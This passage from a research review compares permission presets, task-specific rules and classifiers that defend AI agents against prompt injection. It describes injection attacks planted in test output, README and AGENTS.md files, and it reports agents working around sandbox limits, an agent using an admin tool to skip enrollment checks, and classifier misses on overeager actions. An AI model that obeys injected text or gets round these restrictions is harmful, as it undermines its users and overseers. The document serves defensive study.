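On another benchmark, where the rules allowed many changes once the customer had confirmed them, LeanGuard lowered task success only from 72.7% to 70.9%. Most of the loss in the business test therefore came from the decision to forbid all writes rather than from the checking itself.

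### What restrictions cost stronger agents

Newer and more capable agents also complete less work when a restriction blocks the usual way of doing a task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in coding harnesses, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They ran 89 command-line tasks three times each at every level of restriction. They measured completed work and cost, but not resistance to attacks.

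Under the strictest policy, the agents could write only in a workspace and a few other folders, had no administrator rights and could reach only internet domains on an approved list. This policy is closer to a workspace-write preset than to a read-only one. The operating system and a network proxy enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them in advance.

Under the policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and spent more on average. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its costs rose by 21.4%. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy. With those tasks excluded, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

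Davidovich and colleagues also ran each task's reference solution, which is supplied with the benchmark, under the strictest policy. The reference solution still worked for 50 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those tasks barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For another 32 tasks, the reference solution failed, but the researchers could write one that complied with the policy. The agents' success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

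The owner of an agent can use the same method before choosing a preset. If a person could do the job in the usual way under the proposed restrictions, the agent will probably complete almost as much work with them as without them. Otherwise, the owner can supply what is missing, such as a package or a test result, or give the job to an agent with more access.

Agents blocked by restrictions seldom gave up early. Most of the additional failures came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong solution. In two tasks examined more closely, the typical cost per run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent worked around the restrictions, for example by compiling its own copy of the tools it needed.

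Read-only mode reduced input token use in HarnessSecurity-Bench from about 87 million tokens (pieces of text) to 46 million across the five harnesses with complete records. A ban on all edits probably leaves an agent with little to try, whereas a partial restriction leads it to use more tokens looking for a workaround.

### Letting one agent read and another write

A team of agents can keep most of its usefulness if one agent reads hostile text and a different one makes changes. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested this with CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. An orchestrator divides a bug fix among three subagents: a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier reruns the tests.

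Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the job will need, using only the user's request and the file names. The harness limits the whole team of agents to those files and commands. It then gives each subagent the permissions for its own part of the work and checks every tool request against them.

Suppose the test results contain a false notice that tells the runner to replace a signing key in the source code. The runner can run tests but can't edit source files, so the harness blocks the edit. The patcher can still fix the bug because it has permission to edit the code.

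The researchers compared four ways of setting permissions, using five small Python bugs and 75 runs for each way. Every run contained an attack. They planted the attacks in five places, including the README, the test output and the instruction file AGENTS.md.

| Permissions | Attack worked | Bug fixed | Bug fixed and attack failed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 25 to 28 | 145 s |
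| General list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 24 to 29 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 35 to 42 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 65 to 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, unlike the denylist in HarnessSecurity-Bench. The forbidden list covered familiar dangers such as deleting files in bulk, but the attacker asked for ordinary project work, such as running a utility or editing a file. The shared policy removed permissions that the job didn't need, but it had to allow edits to the source code, so the agent reading the poisoned test results could also make them.

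CapScope's three failures all began with injected text in AGENTS.md. A subagent may have received broader permissions than its work required, or the injected text may have influenced how the orchestrator described that work, and therefore which permissions the subagent received. The upper limit on permissions still applied, but it allowed what the attacker wanted to do.

Seven CapScope runs did not count as successful repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the file with the bug. In two others, the runner found the right fix but the orchestrator didn't pass it to the patcher. In the other three, the agents fixed the bug but ran out of time. Agents often repeated requests that the harness had refused, which contributed to the longer average time.

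Bouras and colleagues used one model, qwen3.5-flash, and didn't let the attacker adapt. CapScope isn't designed to prevent leaks, and a permitted test command can still run hostile code, so it needs a sandbox for both problems.

### Combining security and completed work

The fourth column of the CapScope table gives a range because the published totals don't show how many runs both fixed the bug and suffered a successful attack. If *U* of *N* runs fixed the bug and *A* suffered a successful attack, the number that fixed the bug safely is at least *U* − *A* and at most the smaller of *U* and *N* − *A*. With no restrictions, that is at least 72 − 47 = 25 and at most 75 − 47 = 28. With CapScope, four fewer runs fixed the bug, but more than twice as many fixed it safely.

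*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports a "safe-useful rate", the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and no attack succeeds. When users asked coding agents to run a project's tests, the agents completed the task in 68.7% of runs, which is the only figure an ordinary benchmark would have recorded. The safe-useful rate was 34.9%.

In normal use, most inputs are not hostile, so a restriction usually costs something without preventing an attack. Let *q* be the share of jobs that contain an attack, *D* the damage from a successful one and *V* the value of a finished job. If a restriction lowers attack success by *a* and completed work by *u*, it is worth having when

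*q* × *a* × *D* > *u* × *V*

For CapScope compared with no restrictions, *a* is 44/75 and *u* is 4/75, so *D* must be more than 1/(11*q*) times *V*. If one job in 1,000 is hostile, the damage has to exceed the value of about 91 finished jobs. The damage from an attacker controlling a product's releases would easily exceed that, but the damage from a misleading summary might not. The estimate assumes that CapScope prevents as many repairs when there is no attack, which the researchers didn't test, and it ignores the extra time.

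### What a better test of reviewer presets would measure

A reviewer preset needs to be tested on reviewing jobs, because a building task can't show how much the preset hinders a reviewer. For example, an agent with the preset could judge proposed code changes, some sound and some with a known flaw, both with and without hostile text. The same agent should also do these jobs with full access for comparison.

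The most important harm to count is a wrong verdict. Reviewers miss flaws even when nobody attacks them, so the effect of an attack is

P(approve | flawed change with injection) − P(approve | same flawed change without it)

Making the same comparison for rejections of sound changes would show how easily an attacker can block someone else's work. The test should also check the reasons for a verdict. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a reviewer should identify the actual vulnerability when it blocks a change. If a reviewer rejects a vulnerable change because of an imaginary fault, it is right only by luck, and a maintainer may dismiss the objection.

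Leaks need separate tests, because a ban on writing may not prevent them. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, a fixed list of allowed tools prevented many dangerous configuration changes but not unsafe requests for the network's layout, because the tool for looking it up was on the list. One way to test reviewers for leaks is to put fake secrets in the files and search for them in reports, web requests and every message to another agent.

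The test should record the whole run, because checking only the final report would miss some violations. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* notes that an agent can return a correct, harmless answer after opening something it had no permission to open or passing private text to the wrong agent. If a stronger agent or a merging program acts on the report, the test should include that action too, since a false report may cause harm at that step.

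The attacks also have to be strong enough to reveal a difference. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, ran a live pilot with a current agent, but no attack worked even without the defense, so the pilot couldn't show whether the defense helped. A better test would use several current models, run many more trials and let attackers revise their text against each preset. Even if an attack never succeeds, it takes about 300 independent trials to establish with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%.

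## Would permissions set for each task work better than fixed presets?

A fixed preset gives an agent the same permissions for every task, although different tasks need different ones. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email assistant that needs the tool for sending mail when the user asks it to update a colleague, but not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. If the preset includes the tool, a hostile message in the inbox can get the assistant to send data out during the summary, but without the tool the assistant can't update the colleague.

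Users who keep running into a preset's limits tend to remove them. Claude Code lets them bypass all permission checks. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says many users also add blanket rules for convenience, such as allowing every shell command. Allowing every shell command effectively removes the agent's restrictions.

Permissions set for each task could avoid both problems. A system can choose the agent's tools at the start, limit the arguments of each call (such as the recipient of an email), or ask for approval while the agent works. In each case, a person or program has to decide what the task needs, and current systems often use another language model for this.

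### Choosing the tools before the agent reads anything

*AgentDojo* (2024), a prompt-injection benchmark with 70 tools and 97 user tasks, includes an early defense called the tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task will need, and the harness removes the rest. The model makes its list before any untrusted text arrives, so an injection can't add a tool to it.

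The filter stops many attacks but also some legitimate work. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an agent running GPT-4o. Attack success fell from 24.3% to 4.6%, but so did the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 71.1% to 62.8%. One likely reason is that a request doesn't always show which tools the agent will need. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the agent has to read the email to find out that one item involves posting to Slack.

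AgenTRIM, built by Betser and colleagues, chooses the agent's tools again at every step. It divides them into low-risk tools, which only read, and high-risk tools, which change something. The agent keeps access to all low-risk tools as long as it requests no others. When it requests a high-risk tool, the harness offers only that tool, and a separate judge model has to approve the call. The judge sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. On the same test, attack success fell to 2.3% and completed work rose to 77.1%, but tasks took about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much.

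Unlike the older filter, AgenTRIM chooses tools after the agent may have read hostile text. If a hijacked agent asks for a payment tool, the harness will offer it, and only the judge can then stop the payment. The judge reads a summary based partly on tool results, which an attacker may have written.

Most of the attacks that still worked never reached the judge because they told the agent to visit a web address, which AgenTRIM counts as reading. These attacks succeeded in about half of attempts. Requesting a page can leak data, so a web tool is risky for an agent that can access secrets. Owners can label such tools as high-risk, but Betser and colleagues found that treating every tool as high-risk substantially reduced how much work the agent completed.

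Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, make a tool available when a recorded condition is met, instead of relying on a judge. Their system hides the tool for sending email until a trusted step, such as the user's confirmation, has established the recipient. In their tests, injections couldn't trigger hidden tools, but the defense failed when the injected text could set the condition itself. The system doesn't check what the agent does with a tool once it is available.

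### When the permitted tool is enough for the attack

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Alice a summary of this week's bug reports. The agent needs a tool to read the reports and a tool to send email. One report contains an instruction to send the summary to a different address. A tool filter can't stop the agent from following that instruction, because the attack needs only the tools the task needs.

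A rule about the email tool's arguments can prevent it. In simplified form, the rules for this task might be:

```
allow read_reports
allow send_email when to = "alice@example.com"
```

The harness compares each request with these rules and refuses anything they don't allow.

| What the agent tries to do | Tool filter | Argument rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a bug report | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email the summary to the attacker | Allowed | Blocked |
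| Email Alice the correct summary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email Alice a false summary | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule controls where the message goes but not whether it is true, so an attacker who only wants to mislead Alice can still do so.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested their system of argument rules on 609 AgentDojo attacks, 85 of which (14%) misused a permitted tool. The tool filter worked noticeably worse against those 85 than against the rest. On another benchmark, which includes attacks through an agent's memory, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate from 45.4% to 5.1% for an agent running Llama 3.3 70B. With only the argument checks removed, the rate was 24.0%.

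### Writing new rules for every request

Writing rules by hand for each email would be tedious, so Progent has a model write them. Before any outside text arrives, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first set of rules. An ordinary program enforces them. After a tool returns its result, the model can propose changes, for example if the result is a to-do list that mentions Slack.

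That result may contain an injection, so Progent checks each proposed change with a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the new rules would allow, the solver tests whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent applies a rule change automatically if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade. Any other change needs approval. For example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but later limiting it to messages to the user's own account doesn't. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

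*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that a hostile tool result may cause an update that loosens them. Progent's solver detects any such loosening, but the update still takes effect if the reviewer approves it. In the main Progent tests, Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. That drop reflects how well the model wrote the rules, because with automatic approval the solver never blocked a change. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

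A user's request doesn't always contain the value that a rule needs. If a user asks an agent to pay the account named on a certain bill, the agent doesn't know the account number until it reads the bill. ToolFence can instead record where the value must come from. Its rule would allow one payment, and only to an account number that appears in that bill, so an attacker couldn't substitute another number through a message elsewhere. The rule doesn't prevent the attack if the attacker wrote the bill. In one test, all five unauthorized requests that ToolFence let through came from a single task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord.

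When a task needs a permission that the initial rules left out, ToolFence uses a separate model to decide whether to grant it. In the Llama test, removing these grants lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defense. But attackers can exploit the grants by making a harmful step look necessary. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, ToolFence lowered attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% with the model Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues attribute some of the attacks that still succeeded to grants that were too broad.

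The table shows each system's results on AgentDojo. The rows are not directly comparable because the research groups used different models and mixtures of attacks.

| System | Agent's model | Attack success, off → on | Tasks completed without an attack, off → on | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% | Betser and colleagues |
| Tool filter | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% | Li and colleagues |
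| AgenTRIM | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% | Betser and colleagues |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Shi and colleagues |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | Li and colleagues |

Argument rules let agents complete much more of their work than the tool filter did. ToolFence increased running time by only 63%, whereas CaMeL, which tracks the origin of every value, took almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent. However, these agents ran old models that were easy to hijack. In Progent's tests, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without any defense, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. That model is also long out of date. With a current model, the same fixed attacks would probably show little difference between agents with and without a defense.

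### Can an agent choose the weakest tool that will do?

It would be simpler to give an agent a wide range of tools and rely on it to use the most limited one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They created 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Two language models and human reviewers confirmed that each of the six tools could complete the task alone.

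The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, while the powerful tools worked immediately. The agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted how often it used a powerful tool before it had tried every narrow one.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The errors made a large difference for GPT-5.2, which started with a powerful tool in only five tasks but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

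In one case, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B to enroll a student in a course. When the ordinary enrollment service was briefly unavailable, the agent used an administrator's tool that skipped the enrollment checks, although it had two other ordinary tools left to try.

Nobody was attacking these agents, so the results show what they do by default. An attacker who could make a narrow tool fail might be able to push an agent toward a more powerful one without injecting any instructions.

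Yang and colleagues tried three ways to change the habit:

- **Instructions.** They added a prompt telling agents to prefer tools with fewer privileges and to retry before using stronger ones. This helped, but less so once a narrow tool had failed.
- **General safety training.** Teaching Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests lowered its score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%. Its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
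- **Training on tool choice.** They showed models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability.

After training on tool choice, the best-performing model, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts, still chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 18.9% of tasks. The training tasks used the same pattern of temporary errors as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools. Newer models presumably choose better, but a harness can avoid relying on the agent's choice by not offering the powerful tool.

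### Asking a person or a classifier

Approval during the run lets an agent gain a permission when the need for it becomes clear. But users become less attentive as prompts pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't prove fatigue by itself, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which requires skill and attention.

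Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to make most of these decisions. Edits inside the project and tools on a fixed list, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. Shell commands, web requests and other riskier actions go to the classifier, which starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking. If that check flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before making the final decision.

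The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Claude Code withholds Claude's explanations because they might lead the classifier to make a bad decision. If the classifier refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user. An automated job ends at that point because there is no user to ask.

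Anthropic tested the classifier on harmless actions from its employees' work, on real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on simulated data theft.

| Type of error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing an overeager action | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing simulated data theft | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

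The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, since the first stage alone would block about one harmless action in 12. But adding the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The 83% catch rate for overeager actions is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The simulated thefts are closer to what a hijacked agent would attempt, and about one in 18 succeeded. That rate favors an attacker who can try repeatedly, although the limit on refusals makes repeated attempts within one session harder.

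Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off every check, and it is clearly an improvement for them. It may be worse for someone who reads each request carefully, and Anthropic says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. There is no comparable catch rate for Claude Code's human users, so nobody can say how the classifier compares with a typical tired user.

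### Using a fixed preset as the outer limit

Each of these methods relies on a judgment about a particular task. A model may write a bad rule, a judge may accept a false summary, and a user may approve a prompt without reading it. A preset with three reading tools doesn't depend on judgment during the attack. Its owner can inspect it in a few seconds and test it before any hostile text arrives. Rules that a model writes for each request are harder to check, because the owner may never see them.

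Rules that people write in advance can also be more accurate. On Agent Security Bench, a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded against Progent's model-written rules. Most of these attacks used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a tool the task needed. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules by hand, using their knowledge of which tools to trust, none succeeded.

Fixed and task-specific permissions work well together. Progent supports permanent rules that apply to every task, and anything they forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes later. In its AgentDojo tests, permanent rules also allowed harmless reading tools throughout, so the model had to decide only about the rest. An owner who treats a preset as the outer limit gives the agent only the calls that both layers allow:

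*A*(agent) = *A*(preset) ∩ *A*(task rules)

If the task rules are wrong, or an attacker has manipulated them, the agent still can't do more than the preset permits. For example, a task rule could limit the bug-report reviewer, which has Read, Grep and Glob, to the folder that the bug report mentions. An injection that loosened this rule might expose other folders, but it couldn't give the reviewer a shell or an email tool.

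Task rules add more to a preset when the agent's work varies more. A bug-report reviewer does nearly the same job every time, so a fixed preset fits it well, and task rules mainly help by narrowing which files it can read. A general office assistant may have dozens of tools and need a different few for each request. It would benefit most from argument rules, because any single preset would either allow most attacks or block much of its work, as read-only mode did to building tasks.

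Even precise rules usually apply to one tool call at a time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and favor authorizing each action separately over granting broad trust at the start. They also list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. For instance, an assistant allowed to read any one customer's record could read all of them, one after another. A preset can limit this only if it blocks the agent's access to most of the records from the start.
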